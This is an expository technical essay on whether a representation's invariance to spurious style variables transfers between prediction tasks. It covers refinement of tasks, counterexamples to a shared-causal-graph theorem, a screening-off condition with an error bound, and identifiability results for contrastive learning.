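Bevilacqua and colleagues, who include Mitrovic, do give the missing reason. They train neural networks to carry out classical algorithms one step at a time. Bubble sort, for instance, goes through a list comparing neighbours and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Its first step on the list 2, 1, 3 is to compare 2 with 1 and swap them, and the same is true for the list 2, 1, 5, 3. On the list 2, 5, 1, 3 it compares 2 with 5 and leaves them alone. The two numbers under comparison thus play the role of C for that step, and the rest of the list plays the role of S. (Readers who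 look up the paper should know that its superscripts c and s are the other way round.)

In their theorem, the coarse task is to predict the algorithm's next step, and the reference task is any refinement of it. If a representation is invariant for the refinement when the irrelevant part of the list changes, it is also invariant for the next step. The proof follows the same lines as the one above. They drop the conditioning on the representation because the refinement already contains all the information needed to predict the coarser task.

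Liu and colleagues use the same steps for tasks that share a causal graph, but their condition does not make Y_t a function of Y^R, so dropping R(X) needs a separate justification. The next section shows what happens without that justification.

### A general rule about independence

The theorem is an instance of a rule that Constantinou and Dawid (2015) give in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference*. They call the conditions under which someone collects the data a "regime", such as a particular intervention or no intervention. An experimenter chooses the regime, so it is not random, and the usual definition of conditional independence does not cover it. They extend the definition and check which of the familiar rules still hold. Under the extended definition, it is still true that if a variable is independent of the regime given some information, then so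 is every function of that variable. Theorem 1 follows by taking Y^R as the variable, R(X) as the information and g as the function.

The rule also proves the theorem for Liu and colleagues' definition of invariance, which compares each intervention with the untouched data, because those data count as one more regime. Overlap carries over too, because it depends on which values of R(X) can occur, not on the target. So a representation that passes the breed test vacuously passes the test for dogs and cats just as vacuously.

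Real training never makes the breed probabilities exactly equal under every style, but merging classes cannot increase the discrepancy. Suppose the probabilities of two dog breeds and two cat breeds change from 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.48, 0.21, 0.20 and 0.11 under another background. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.02. For dogs against cats it is 0.01, because the changes in the two dog breeds partly cancel. Merging classes also cannot increase the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Mitrovic and colleagues use in training.

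Theorem 1 transfers only invariance. The paper's conclusion that R(X) "generalizes" to the whole family suggests more than this, because the theorem also covers the useless constant representation of the previous section. Accuracy also passes from fine to coarse, but for a separate and simpler reason. If a program names the right breed for 90% of photographs, then translating its answers into "dog" or "cat" gives the right species for at least 90%, since a wrong breed may still belong to the right species.

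### Why the converse fails

Invariance for a coarse task does not guarantee invariance for a finer one. In the same 1,000 photographs, let R(X) indicate whether the coat stands out from the background. A coat stands out if it is dark against a pale background or pale against a dark one. The table gives the probability of each breed among the 500 animals whose coats stand out.

| Background | Terrier | Pug | Persian | Siamese | Any dog |
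|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pale | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| dark | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The probability of "dog" is 0.7 against both backgrounds, whether or not the animal stands out, so the representation is invariant for telling dogs from cats. It is not invariant for breed, because the probability that an animal that stands out is a terrier falls from 0.5 to 0.2 when the editor darkens the background. A program that learned from pale backgrounds to guess "terrier" whenever the coat stands out would be right half the time against pale backgrounds and a fifth of the time against dark ones.

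This representation doesn't help predict species, since 70% of all the animals are dogs anyway, but the converse also fails for representations that do help. If we add a second entry to R(X) that correctly records whether the animal is a dog or a cat, the species is certain whatever the background, so the representation is invariant and perfectly accurate for the coarse task. Among the dogs that stand out, however, the share of terriers is still 71% against a pale background and 29% against a dark one.

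So the theorem does not guarantee that a representation shown to be invariant on "dog or cat" will also be invariant on breeds. For the guarantee to apply, the reference task has to be at least as fine as every task the representation is later used for.

### Several coarse tasks do not add up to a fine one

A representation that is invariant for each of several coarse tasks need not be invariant for a finer task, even when the coarse labels together determine the finer one. In Mitrovic and colleagues' illustration, the labels "animal or not" and "aquatic or not" together determine the four-way label, but invariance for both does not guarantee invariance for the four-way task.

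Let C1 be 1 for animals and 0 otherwise, C2 be 1 for aquatic things and 0 otherwise, and S be 1 if the picture is in colour and 0 if it is grey. The three are independent, and each is 1 with probability 1/2. Suppose the program receives only X = C1 xor C2 xor S, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1 and 0 otherwise. The representation leaves X unchanged, so R(X) = X.

| Example | C1 (animal) | C2 (aquatic) | C1 xor C2 | R(X) in grey | R(X) in colour |
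|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dolphin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ship | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| chair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If all the pictures are grey, R(X) = 1 for dogs and ships. If all the pictures are in colour, R(X) = 1 for dolphins and chairs. In either case, half of the things with R(X) = 1 are animals and half are aquatic. The same holds for R(X) = 0. R(X) is therefore invariant for both C1 and C2, and not vacuously, since it takes both values under each intervention.

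The task C1 xor C2 is to decide whether exactly one of the two properties is present. When R(X) = 1, the answer is always yes for grey pictures and always no for coloured ones, so R(X) is not invariant for this task. It cannot be invariant for the four-way task either. The four-way label determines C1 xor C2, so by Theorem 1, if R(X) were invariant for the four-way task, it would also be invariant for C1 xor C2.

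The problem arises because S affects the relationship between the two labels without affecting either label by itself. The limited input is not the cause, since every figure would be the same if the program received C1, C2 and S separately and R(X) kept only whether an odd number of them were 1.

Constantinou and Dawid prove a rule for combining independences that gives the missing condition. If C1 is independent of the regime given R(X), and C2 is independent of the regime given both R(X) and C1, then the pair of C1 and C2 is independent of the regime given R(X). Independence of C2 from the regime given R(X) alone is not enough. In the example, if R(X) = 1 and the picture shows an animal, the animal is a dog in grey and a dolphin in colour, so C2 depends on the regime once C1 is known.

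Testing a representation on twenty yes-or-no tasks one at a time therefore doesn't establish invariance for the combined task, which may have up to 2^20 (about a million) classes. Nobody is likely to collect labels for that many classes, and someone who doesn't yet know the later tasks can't even define the classes.

### Telling every example apart

Mitrovic and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every training example its own label. This task, known as instance discrimination, refines every other task on the training data, because each class contains only one example and so can't mix examples that another task labels differently. It is also the finest refinement possible, since a class with one member can't be divided. The labels can be assigned automatically, and contrastive learning, a common way to train on pictures without human labels, uses this task. A program is given an edited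 version of one picture and has to pick out another version of the same picture from among versions of many others.

On this account, contrastive learning can prepare a representation for tasks not specified in advance, because all of them are coarser than the task of telling the examples apart. Mitrovic and colleagues expect that a coarser reference task would need less data, as long as it still refined the later tasks, and they suggest using existing knowledge about the examples to group them. They left testing such groupings to future work.

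The argument covers only the training examples, because the function g lists the species for each numbered training example and has no entry for a new picture. Suppose someone writes the result of a coin toss beside each training picture. The picture's number determines the toss, so instance discrimination refines "heads or tails" just as it refines "dog or cat". A representation that is invariant for the numbers is then also invariant for the tosses, and if it identifies every picture, a program could use it to report every toss correctly. But it wouldn't help predict the toss for a new picture. Theorem 1 applies equally to both tasks, so something else must make dogs and cats predictable in new pictures.

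Treating every possible picture as part of the data would give each one a number, but it would not solve the problem. Suppose a representation assigns every picture its own list of numbers, the same for all edited versions of that picture. If we shuffle which picture gets which list, the representation still distinguishes the pictures as well as before, and it is still invariant for instance discrimination and so for dogs against cats. But pictures of dogs no longer have similar lists, so a program that learns from a few labelled examples has no basis for recognising another dog.

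Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem based on this idea in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*. They assume that edited versions of different inputs never coincide, that half the inputs belong to each of two classes, and that the representation's lists of numbers are short compared with the number of inputs. Then for any representation, there is another that does at least as well at the contrastive task but from which a linear classifier predicts the class little better than chance. Such a classifier compares a weighted sum of the numbers with zero. The theorem covers the whole population of inputs, so more training data would not remove the bad representation.

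They also built a small example in which each input is a string of +1s and −1s, the label depends only on the first few entries, and an edit shrinks the rest by a random factor. Shrinking keeps the signs, so the edited string still determines the original. Two representations reach the same low contrastive loss of 4.939, yet one allows 100% accuracy on the label and the other 50%. When they restricted training to linear representations, the loss was worse, at 5.134, but the accuracy was 99.5%. A more flexible network with a loss of 5.039 reached only 74.1% accuracy.

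Mitrovic and colleagues suggest why similar pictures might end up with similar representations. Edited versions of two stingray photographs may look much alike, perhaps because both crops show the same patch of skin. Training pulls each photograph's representation towards those of its own edited versions, which indirectly pulls the two photographs' representations together. This requires the edited versions to be similar enough and the representation to change smoothly from one picture to the next.

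Saunshi and colleagues tested how much the edited versions of different photographs overlap in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network to identify which of 5,000 photographs of the same class an edited version came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time on new edited versions. Versions of different photographs therefore almost never coincide. They may still be close enough for a smooth representation to treat them alike, but whether it does depends on the network as well as on the edits.

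Another of their experiments supports this. They added a few pseudorandom pixels to each photograph, which were enough to identify the photograph from any edited version without using what it showed. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached a much lower contrastive loss than a ResNet, but their representations were almost useless for recognising the ten classes. The ResNet ignored the added pixels, and its representations still worked well for recognising the classes.

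## Why a shared causal graph is not enough

Refinement is a demanding condition. If reviews are labeled only "positive" and "negative", the reference task is very coarse, and the theorem for refinements applies to almost no other tasks. Liu and colleagues state a theorem that would remove this obstacle. It says that invariance carries over from the reference task Y^R to every task in a family as long as Y^R "covers" the causal relationships in the family. They take this to mean that an invariant model must be robust for all tasks that follow the same causal graph.

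The theorem is false as stated, but true with an extra condition. The two counterexamples below, the repaired theorem and its error bound do not come from a published paper, but all are short enough to check by hand.

### Relationship cover

Liu and colleagues define relationship cover for sets of arrows in a graph. One set covers another if every subset of the second is also a subset of the first, which means that the first contains every arrow in the second. A reference task covers a family of tasks if its causal graph covers the graph of each task in the family. The arrows C → Y^R and C → Y_t have to count as the same arrow, because otherwise no task could cover a different one.

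The wording closely follows Mitrovic and colleagues' definition of a finer task, with arrows in place of classes. But fineness is a relation between labels, as when the breed fixes the species, while cover is a relation between lists of causes. The difference matters because two labels can have the same causes without either being predictable from the other. For example, a person's blood group and eye colour both depend on their genes, but nobody can work out one from the other.

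Liu and colleagues draw the core part of their graph as a single node, so every task that fits the graph has the same three arrows. Every such task therefore covers every other, and the theorem would imply that invariance carries over from species to breed as well as from breed to species. The previous section's example of coats that stand out from the background shows that this is false.

### The two proofs side by side

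The proof in Liu and colleagues has three equalities, written here with sums instead of integrals:

P(Y_t | R(X)) = Σ_k P(Y_t | Y^R = k) × P(Y^R = k | R(X))

= Σ_k P(Y_t | Y^R = k) × P(Y^R = k | do(S = s), R(X))

= P(Y_t | do(S = s), R(X)).

They give no reason for the first equality. The second is the assumption that R(X) is invariant for Y^R. They justify the third by arguing that the relation between the two labels does not depend on S, so P(Y_t | Y^R) = P(Y_t | do(S = s), Y^R).

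By the law of total probability, the first factor in each sum should be the probability of Y_t given both Y^R and R(X). The first equality drops R(X) from that factor without the intervention, and the third requires dropping it under the intervention. The table compares the justifications available for this step in the two settings.

| Step | Y^R refines Y_t | The tasks share a graph |
|---|---|---|
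| Split by the value of Y^R | total probability | total probability |
| Drop R(X) | Y^R fixes Y_t, so R(X) can add nothing | no justification |
| Treat P(Y_t \| Y^R) as the same under do(S = s) | Y^R fixes Y_t in the same way throughout | S influences neither label |
| Swap one intervention for another in P(Y^R \| R(X)) | invariance for Y^R | invariance for Y^R |

So Liu and colleagues keep the step that drops R(X) but give up the assumption that made it free.

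### Tasty burgers and large burgers

Let C1 be 1 if a restaurant's burgers are tasty, C2 be 1 if they are large, and S be 1 if its portions of fries are large. The three are independent, and each is 1 with probability 1/2. The core part is the pair (C1, C2). A reviewer reports only whether the burgers are tasty and whether the burgers and fries differ in size. The input is therefore X = (C1, C2 xor S), and the representation is R(X) = X.

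The reference task is to predict whether the burgers are tasty (Y^R = C1), and the other is to predict whether they are large (Y_t = C2). Both tasks fit the graph because the core part C determines each target, the fries S influence neither, and C and S are independent.

| R(X) | P(Y^R = 1), always | P(Y_t = 1), untouched data | P(Y_t = 1), do(S = 0) | P(Y_t = 1), do(S = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
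| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

R(X) is invariant for Y^R because the first remark shows whether the burgers are tasty, whatever anyone does to the fries. This invariance is not vacuous, since all four values of R(X) occur under both interventions. For Y_t, however, R(X) fails both definitions of invariance. A remark that the burgers and fries differ in size means that the burgers are large if someone makes all the fries small, but that the burgers are small if someone makes all the fries large. A program that learned to judge the burgers' size from reviews of meals with small fries would be wrong on every review of a meal with large fries.

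The proof fails at its third equality, as the case R(X) = (1, 1) under do(S = 0) shows. The first two lines both equal 1/2, which is the correct probability in the untouched data, but the third equality then requires 1/2 to equal 1. The reason given for this equality is true, since tasty burgers are large half the time whether the fries are large or small. But that is a fact about Y_t given Y^R alone, and the equality requires a fact about Y_t given both Y^R and R(X).

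The first equality holds only because S is a fair coin. If the fries were small in 80% of the untouched reviews, P(Y_t = 1) would be 0.8 among the reviews that report a difference in size, while P(Y_t = 1 | Y^R) would still be 0.5. The proof would then fail at its first line too.

The figures would be the same if the review reported all three facts and R(X) left some of them out. So the limited input does not cause the problem here, just as it did not in the previous section's example of animals and aquatic things.

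The failure also occurs with functions less artificial than exclusive-or. In a photograph, the brightness of an animal's fur depends on both its coat and the light. Suppose the brightness is the sum of coat colour (0 for dark, 1 for pale) and light (0 for dim, 1 for bright). A representation that records the species and the brightness is invariant for species but not for coat colour, because a brightness of 1 means a pale coat in dim light but a dark coat in bright light.

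### Giving the reference task more causes

One could reasonably reply that the two tasks in the burger example share a graph only because it lumps taste and size together as C. In a more detailed graph, with separate nodes for taste (C1) and size (C2), taste is the only cause of Y^R and size is the only cause of Y_t. The graph for Y_t then has an arrow from C2 to the target that the graph for Y^R lacks, so relationship cover fails and the theorem does not apply.

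This rules out the first example as a counterexample to the theorem, but a small variation on it is still one. Let C1, C2 and S be as before, and let the reference task be Y^R = C1 xor C2, which is true when the burgers have exactly one of the two merits. Let X = (C1 xor C2, C2 xor S), and again let R(X) = X and Y_t = C2. Both C1 and C2 are now causes of Y^R, so every cause of Y_t is also a cause of Y^R, and relationship cover holds in the detailed graph.

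| Burgers | Y^R = C1 xor C2 | Y_t = C2 | R(X), small fries | R(X), large fries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tasty and large | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| tasty and small | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| bland and large | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| bland and small | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The first entry of R(X) always gives the correct answer to the reference task. Burger size matches the second entry when the fries are small and is its opposite when the fries are large, so the prediction of Y_t flips exactly as before. The reason offered for the last equality also holds here. Half of the burgers with exactly one merit are large, and so are half of the other burgers.

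Requiring the two tasks to have identical causes would not help either. If Y_t is 1 only when the burgers are both tasty and large, then C1 and C2 are causes of both targets. But in the table, R(X) = (0, 1) comes from tasty, large burgers when the fries are small and from bland, small burgers when the fries are large, so the correct Y_t for that value of R(X) changes from 1 to 0.

This last case shows that a condition that depends only on which arrows the tasks have cannot fix the problem. The two tasks have exactly the same arrows, so any such condition that holds between a task and itself also holds between these two, even though invariance does not carry over here.

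A shared causal graph does not guarantee that invariance on one task carries over to another, but this does not tell us how often trained networks fail in this way. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) used synthetic images to control what varied and found that models mostly kept a high degree of invariance in new settings.

### The condition that was missing

The graph implies that C screens Y_t off from R(X), so someone who knows C learns nothing more about Y_t from R(X). But Y^R is only an effect of C, and someone who knows an effect can usually still learn more about its cause. For example, someone who knows that the burgers are tasty can still learn their size from the second remark if they know the size of the fries, which they do under an intervention on S.

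Suppose R(X) is invariant for Y^R. It is then invariant for Y_t too if two conditions hold under every intervention do(S = s):

1. Y^R screens Y_t off from R(X), so that P(Y_t | Y^R, R(X)) = P(Y_t | Y^R).
2. P(Y_t | Y^R) does not depend on s.

For the proof, write P_s for probabilities under do(S = s), and q(y | k) for the probability that Y_t = y given Y^R = k, which by the second condition is the same for every s. Then

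P_s(Y_t = y | R(X) = r) = Σ_k P_s(Y_t = y | Y^R = k, R(X) = r) × P_s(Y^R = k | R(X) = r)

= Σ_k q(y | k) × P_s(Y^R = k | R(X) = r).

The first line is the law of total probability, and the second uses both conditions. In the second line, q does not depend on s, and the other factor does not depend on s because R(X) is invariant for Y^R. The probability of Y_t is therefore the same under every intervention.

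This proves the result for Mitrovic and colleagues' definition, which compares interventions with one another. Liu and colleagues' definition also involves the untouched data, so both conditions must hold there with the same q. They always do when S has no causes, because the untouched data are then a mixture of the interventional data.

The second condition also holds automatically in the shared graph, because setting S cannot change the relationship between the two labels if S influences neither. Liu and colleagues were therefore right about this condition, which is the one they named. The whole difficulty lies in the first condition.

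The screening off needs to hold under each intervention, not only in the untouched data. In the first burger example, Y^R screens Y_t off from R(X) in the untouched data, because the second remark carries no information about the size of the burgers as long as the fries vary at random. A researcher who checked the condition only on ordinary reviews would therefore not find the problem.

### The same problem in medical trials

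Statisticians face a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements that stand in for a slower outcome. For example, a cancer drug trial might measure tumour shrinkage instead of survival. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) uses two assumptions that correspond closely to the two conditions above. "Surrogacy" means that the treatment gives no further information about the outcome once the surrogate and the patient's characteristics at the start are known. "Comparability" means that the relation between surrogate and outcome carries over from one study to another. The calculation is the same weighted sum if we replace the treatment with R(X), the surrogate with Y^R, the outcome with Y_t and the study with the intervention on S.

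*On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) points out that surrogacy can fail when the surrogate and the outcome have an unmeasured common cause, even if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) gives a simple example. Let T be 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, and let U be a hidden trait unrelated to T. The surrogate M (renamed here to avoid a clash with S) equals T + U, and the outcome equals M + U. The treatment affects the outcome only through M. But U equals M − T, so the outcome equals 2M − T, and the treatment still helps to predict it once M is known. Among patients with M = 3, the untreated have U = 3 and an outcome of 6, while the treated have U = 2 and an outcome of 5.

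The core part C corresponds to U. It causes both labels, and R(X) contains information about it that Y^R does not. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* adds that the assumptions behind surrogacy often fail even in perfect randomised trials, because researchers can randomise the treatment but usually not the surrogate. The designer of a reference task has one advantage, because they can make the labels of Y^R fine enough to determine Y_t, whereas nobody can make tumour size determine survival.

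The theorem in Liu and colleagues appears to have no published correction, and relationship cover appears not to have been used since. Papers that borrow this style of argument have used refinements, as Bevilacqua and colleagues did for algorithms. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, did the same for contrastive learning on adversarial data, which are inputs with tiny changes chosen to mislead the model. They assume the usual graph, but they also give each data point its own label, which refines any later task. This lets them extend independence of style to later classification tasks. Elsewhere in their argument, they explicitly assume that the original input gives no further information about this label once the adversarial version is known. That is also a screening-off assumption, and stating it lets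 readers ask whether it is true.

### Which tasks qualify

If Y^R screens Y_t off from the whole input X, then it also screens Y_t off from every R(X), because R(X) contains no information that X lacks. We can therefore judge a task before training a representation. In the table below, the reference task is to name an animal's breed from a photograph, and S is the background.

| Target | Qualifies? | Reason |
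|---|---|---|
| dog or cat | yes | the breed fixes the species |
| dog or cat, with 5% of labels flipped at random | yes | the errors have nothing to do with the picture |
| the result of an unrelated coin toss | yes | neither the breed nor the picture helps to predict it |
| coat colour | no | the picture shows more about the coat than the breed does |
| which individual animal it is | no | one breed includes many animals |
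| dog or cat, from someone who makes more mistakes against dark backgrounds | no | the background influences the label |

The error rate may differ from breed to breed. A person who takes one pug in ten for a cat, but never a terrier, still produces labels that qualify, as long as nothing else about the photograph affects which pugs they get wrong. (Noisy labels that influence S, so that the background depends on the label, raise a separate problem that comes up later.)

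Noise in the reference label causes more trouble. Suppose half of all burgers are tasty and two readers judge each one, and each reader is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. Let Y^R be the first reader's label and Y_t the second's. If the first reader says "tasty", the second agrees with probability 82%. If we also know from R(X) that the burger really is tasty, that probability rises to 90%. So Y^R does not screen off Y_t from R(X), even though both readers are answering the same question.

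Invariance still transfers in this example, but for a different reason. The probability that the first reader says "tasty" is 0.1 + 0.8 × P(tasty | R(X)). If an intervention on S does not change this probability, it cannot change P(tasty | R(X)), which is the only thing the second reader's label depends on. Screening off is therefore sufficient for transfer but not necessary. A simpler example is R(X) = (C1, C2), which is invariant for both the taste and the size of the burgers, though neither predicts the other.

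Constantinou and Dawid's rule for combining independences, from the previous section, gives a weaker sufficient condition, under which P(Y_t | Y^R, R(X)) may depend on R(X) but not on the intervention. But this has to be checked separately for each representation, and anyone with the labels to check it could instead test directly whether R(X) is invariant for Y_t.

A stronger requirement on the representation is counterfactual invariance, which means that R(X) never changes with S. Such a representation is invariant for every target that S does not influence, even without relationship cover or screening off. The representations in the two burger examples are not counterfactually invariant, because their second entry changes with the fries. The training penalty in Liu and colleagues would not penalize this change, because it applies to changes in the prediction for the training task, and the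 prediction of Y^R never changes in either example.

### When the conditions nearly hold

In practice, representations are at best approximately invariant, and labels seldom screen one another off exactly. The repaired theorem's guarantee weakens gradually as these errors grow. Let e be the largest total variation distance between the predictions of Y^R from the same value of R(X) under any two interventions. Let d be the largest total variation distance, under any intervention, between the distribution of Y_t given both Y^R and R(X) and its distribution q given Y^R alone. If the second condition holds exactly, the predictions of Y_t shift by at most e + 2d between any two interventions.

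The proof uses the prediction that would be correct if the screening off were exact, namely

Q_s(y | r) = Σ_k q(y | k) × P_s(Y^R = k | R(X) = r).

Write Q_i and Q_j for this prediction under do(S = s_i) and do(S = s_j).

1. The true prediction of Y_t under s_i is within d of Q_i. Both are averages over k with the same weights, and the distributions being averaged differ by at most d.
2. Q_i is within e of Q_j. They apply the same table q to two distributions of Y^R that are at most e apart, and applying the same table to both cannot push them further apart. (Merging breeds into species, as in the previous section, is a special case.)
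3. Q_j is within d of the true prediction under s_j, for the same reason as in the first step.

Adding the three distances gives e + 2d.

No smaller bound holds in general. In the first burger example, e is 0 because the predictions of Y^R never change. The probability of large burgers is 1/2 given Y^R alone and either 0 or 1 given both Y^R and R(X), so d is 1/2. The bound is then 1, and the predictions of burger size shift by 1, from certainty that the burgers are large to certainty that they are small.

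The 350 pugs from the previous section, 100 dark and 250 pale, provide a milder case. Suppose the person sorting photographs into dogs and cats labels 9 of the dark pugs and 5 of the pale ones as cats, and makes no other mistakes. The error rate is 4% for all pugs but 9% for dark pugs, so d is 0.05. If the breed predictions shift by 0.02 when the background changes, the species predictions shift by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.12.

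That figure is higher than necessary. Step 1 needs only the average discrepancy over the breeds, which is about 0.01 because pugs are only about a fifth of the animals with dark coats. This lowers the bound to about 0.04. If the sorter also makes the same proportion of mistakes on dark pugs against every background, the weaker condition above holds exactly, and the shift is at most 0.02. The full 2d is needed only when R(X) is misleading in opposite directions under different interventions, as with the remark about the sizes of the burgers and fries.

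Measuring d requires examples with both labels under each intervention, and a researcher who has those could measure the shift in Y_t directly. The bound is more useful before such data exist, when someone knows enough about how people will label the examples to estimate how much their mistakes could depend on the picture.

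## Recovering everything the family could need

The screening-off condition is easiest to satisfy when the reference task is C itself. Suppose the family contains every task whose target depends only on C and noise independent of the input. Given C, R(X) then provides no further information about any of these targets, and setting S does not change how they depend on C. Both conditions of the repaired theorem hold, so a representation that is invariant for C is invariant for the whole family. The converse also holds because the family includes predicting C.

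A constant representation is still invariant for C, so we also need R(X) to preserve C. If R(X) determines C, it meets Liu and colleagues' definition for every task in the family, and a predictor based on it can do as well on each task as one that receives C directly. Such a representation exists only if the input X determines C.

### When the input does not determine C

The causal graph does not guarantee this. The review that reported only whether the burgers and the fries were equally good is a counterexample. In symbols, let C and S be independent coin flips, with Y = C and X = C xor S. Setting S to 0 makes X always equal to Y, and setting S to 1 makes X always the opposite of Y.

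No representation of X can fix this, even with a larger network or more data. X has only two values. If R(X) keeps them distinct, its meaning reverses just as that of X does, and if R(X) merges them, it is constant.

Suppose X = C + 2S instead. The graph has the same arrows, but C is 1 exactly when X is odd. The arrows show which variables influence the input, but not whether those variables can be recovered from it.

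### What a single target reveals about C

Even when X determines C, training on one target may not recover C. Bing and colleagues studied a favourable case, in which the target is a function f of several latent causes plus noise with mean zero, and different inputs always come from different values of the causes. They looked for the predictor with the smallest worst-case squared error when an opponent may set all the causes to any values. Only one predictor achieves this, because if a predictor differs from f for some values of the causes, the opponent can choose those values and raise the error above the variance of the noise.

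The representation inside that predictor can still take many forms. Bing and colleagues proved that knowing f is linear does not help determine it. If the target is Z1 plus noise, for example, the representation could replace a second cause Z2 with its cube without changing any prediction. A linear target constrains the representation in only one direction, so constraining it in every direction would take about as many targets as there are causes.

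Replacing Z2 with its cube would not harm the family of tasks, because a later predictor could take the cube root. The greater danger is that the representation could leave out Z2, since this target does not require it. A representation containing only the best guess of Y solves the problem equally well, but would be useless for any task that needs Z2.

### Pairs of inputs that share C

Pairs of inputs provide information about C without any target. In von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, each pair consists of two views of one example, such as a photograph and an edited version of it. The views have the same C but may differ in S, which can consist of several variables. The theory has five assumptions:

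- The input is a smooth, invertible function of C and S, with a smooth inverse. This rules out examples like C xor S.
- C is exactly the same in both views.
- Every variable in S changes in some of the pairs, though not necessarily in all of them or on its own. Its new value can fall anywhere close to the old one.
- C and S are continuous, and almost every combination of their values is possible.
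- The number of variables in C is known.

C and S do not have to be independent, although Mitrovic and colleagues assume they are. C may even influence S, as long as it does not determine S.

The goal is block-identification, a term used by von Kügelgen and colleagues. A representation block-identifies C if it equals h(C) for some invertible function h, so it contains everything about C and depends on nothing else. If C consists of the taste and the size of a burger, the representation might contain their sum and difference, from which both can be recovered. *Variance Fingerprints* (2026) notes that this mixing can remain even if the variables in C must be conditionally independent. It makes individual entries harder for a researcher to interpret, but it is not a drawback for the family of tasks because later predictors can undo h.

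Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that three ways of training block-identify C. The main step, shared by all three proofs, shows that the learned content does not depend on S. Training makes the learned content the same in both views of a pair with probability one. Suppose it still depended on the brightness of the light in some photograph. Because the functions involved are smooth, at least one entry of the learned content would steadily rise or fall as the brightness passed through a small interval. If one view were slightly brighter than the middle of that interval and the other slightly darker, that entry would differ between them, as it would in all sufficiently similar pairs. Such pairs occur with positive probability, since the brightness sometimes changes and can take any nearby value. This contradicts the learned content being the same in both views with probability one, so it depends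 only on C.

It remains to show that nothing in C has been lost, and here the three theorems differ:

1. **A generative model.** The researcher fits a model of how C and S produce the pairs. If the model satisfies the assumptions above and matches the distribution of pairs exactly, its latent variables are an invertible function of the true ones. The part it reserves for C has the right number of entries and depends only on C, so it must preserve all of C.
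2. **An invertible encoder.** The researcher trains an invertible network so that the first few entries of its output, as many as there are variables in C, are the same for both views. The network cannot discard information, so the argument is the same.
3. **Agreement plus maximum entropy.** The network need not be invertible. Its output has as many entries as C has variables, each between 0 and 1. Training makes the two views agree while maximising the entropy of the outputs, which is greatest when they are spread evenly over all possible values.

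In the third case, the proof constructs a representation that achieves both perfect agreement and maximum entropy. It replaces the first variable in C with its rank, meaning the proportion of examples with a lower value. It replaces the second with its rank among examples that have the same first value, and so on. These ranks depend only on C and are spread evenly. Since a representation can achieve both aims together, every optimal representation must do so.

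An optimal representation must then be invertible in C. This is easiest to see when C is a single number. If two values of C gave the same output, the output would have to turn around somewhere between them, as a ball thrown upwards does at its highest point. Outputs would pile up near the turning point and could not be evenly spread.

The third theorem is the closest to practice because contrastive learning approximates agreement plus maximum entropy as the number of other pictures in the comparison grows. The theorem therefore offers an explanation of why contrastive learning often works. However, it applies only to the best possible solution with unlimited data, and nobody knows how many variables C has in a real photograph. In simulations, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that a representation with fewer entries than C has variables captured a mixture of part of C, while one with more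 entries also encoded S in the spare ones, because that increased the entropy.

The edits also determine what the method treats as C. If no edit changes the background, the representation will preserve it, even if the researcher meant to exclude it. An edit that alters part of C will remove that part from the representation, including information that some tasks may need.

### Why S may still be predictable

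Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the third theorem on artificial data with five variables in C and five in S. They trained a network on pairs with contrastive learning, then used regression to predict the true C and S from its output. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the regression explains.

| Chance that each variable in S changes | Correlation within C and within S | S depends on C | R² for C | R² for S |
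|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | no | no | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | no | no | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | yes | no | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | yes | yes | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The network recovers C almost perfectly in every row. The 0.80 for S in the last row is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that changing S while C stays fixed does not change the representation. In that row, S is a linear function of C plus noise, so a representation of C can still predict S fairly well. For instance, if a spurious variable equals a core variable plus independent noise with a quarter of the core variable's variance, even a perfect copy of the core variable gives an R² of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80. Likewise, if good fries accompany good burgers 90% of the time, someone who knows only about the burgers can guess the fries correctly 90% of the time.

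This explanation does not account for the 0.37 in the third row, where S does not depend on C. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute it to the correlations within C, which let about three numbers capture nearly all of C, leaving room in the other two for S. So some of S does leak into the representation in the third row. The last row has the same correlations, so part of the 0.80 may be leakage too. R² cannot separate the two causes, but changing S while holding C fixed and measuring how far the representation moves would test for leakage directly.

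### Object class in rendered pictures

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also built Causal3DIdent, a dataset of computer-rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a cow. The pictures also vary in the object's position, rotation and colour, the background colour, and the spotlight's position and colour. They made pairs either by editing the finished pictures or by rendering the scene again with some of these properties changed. A network turned each picture into eight numbers, and they tried to predict the properties from those numbers.

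| How they made the views | Class | Background colour | Spotlight position |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| large crops | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
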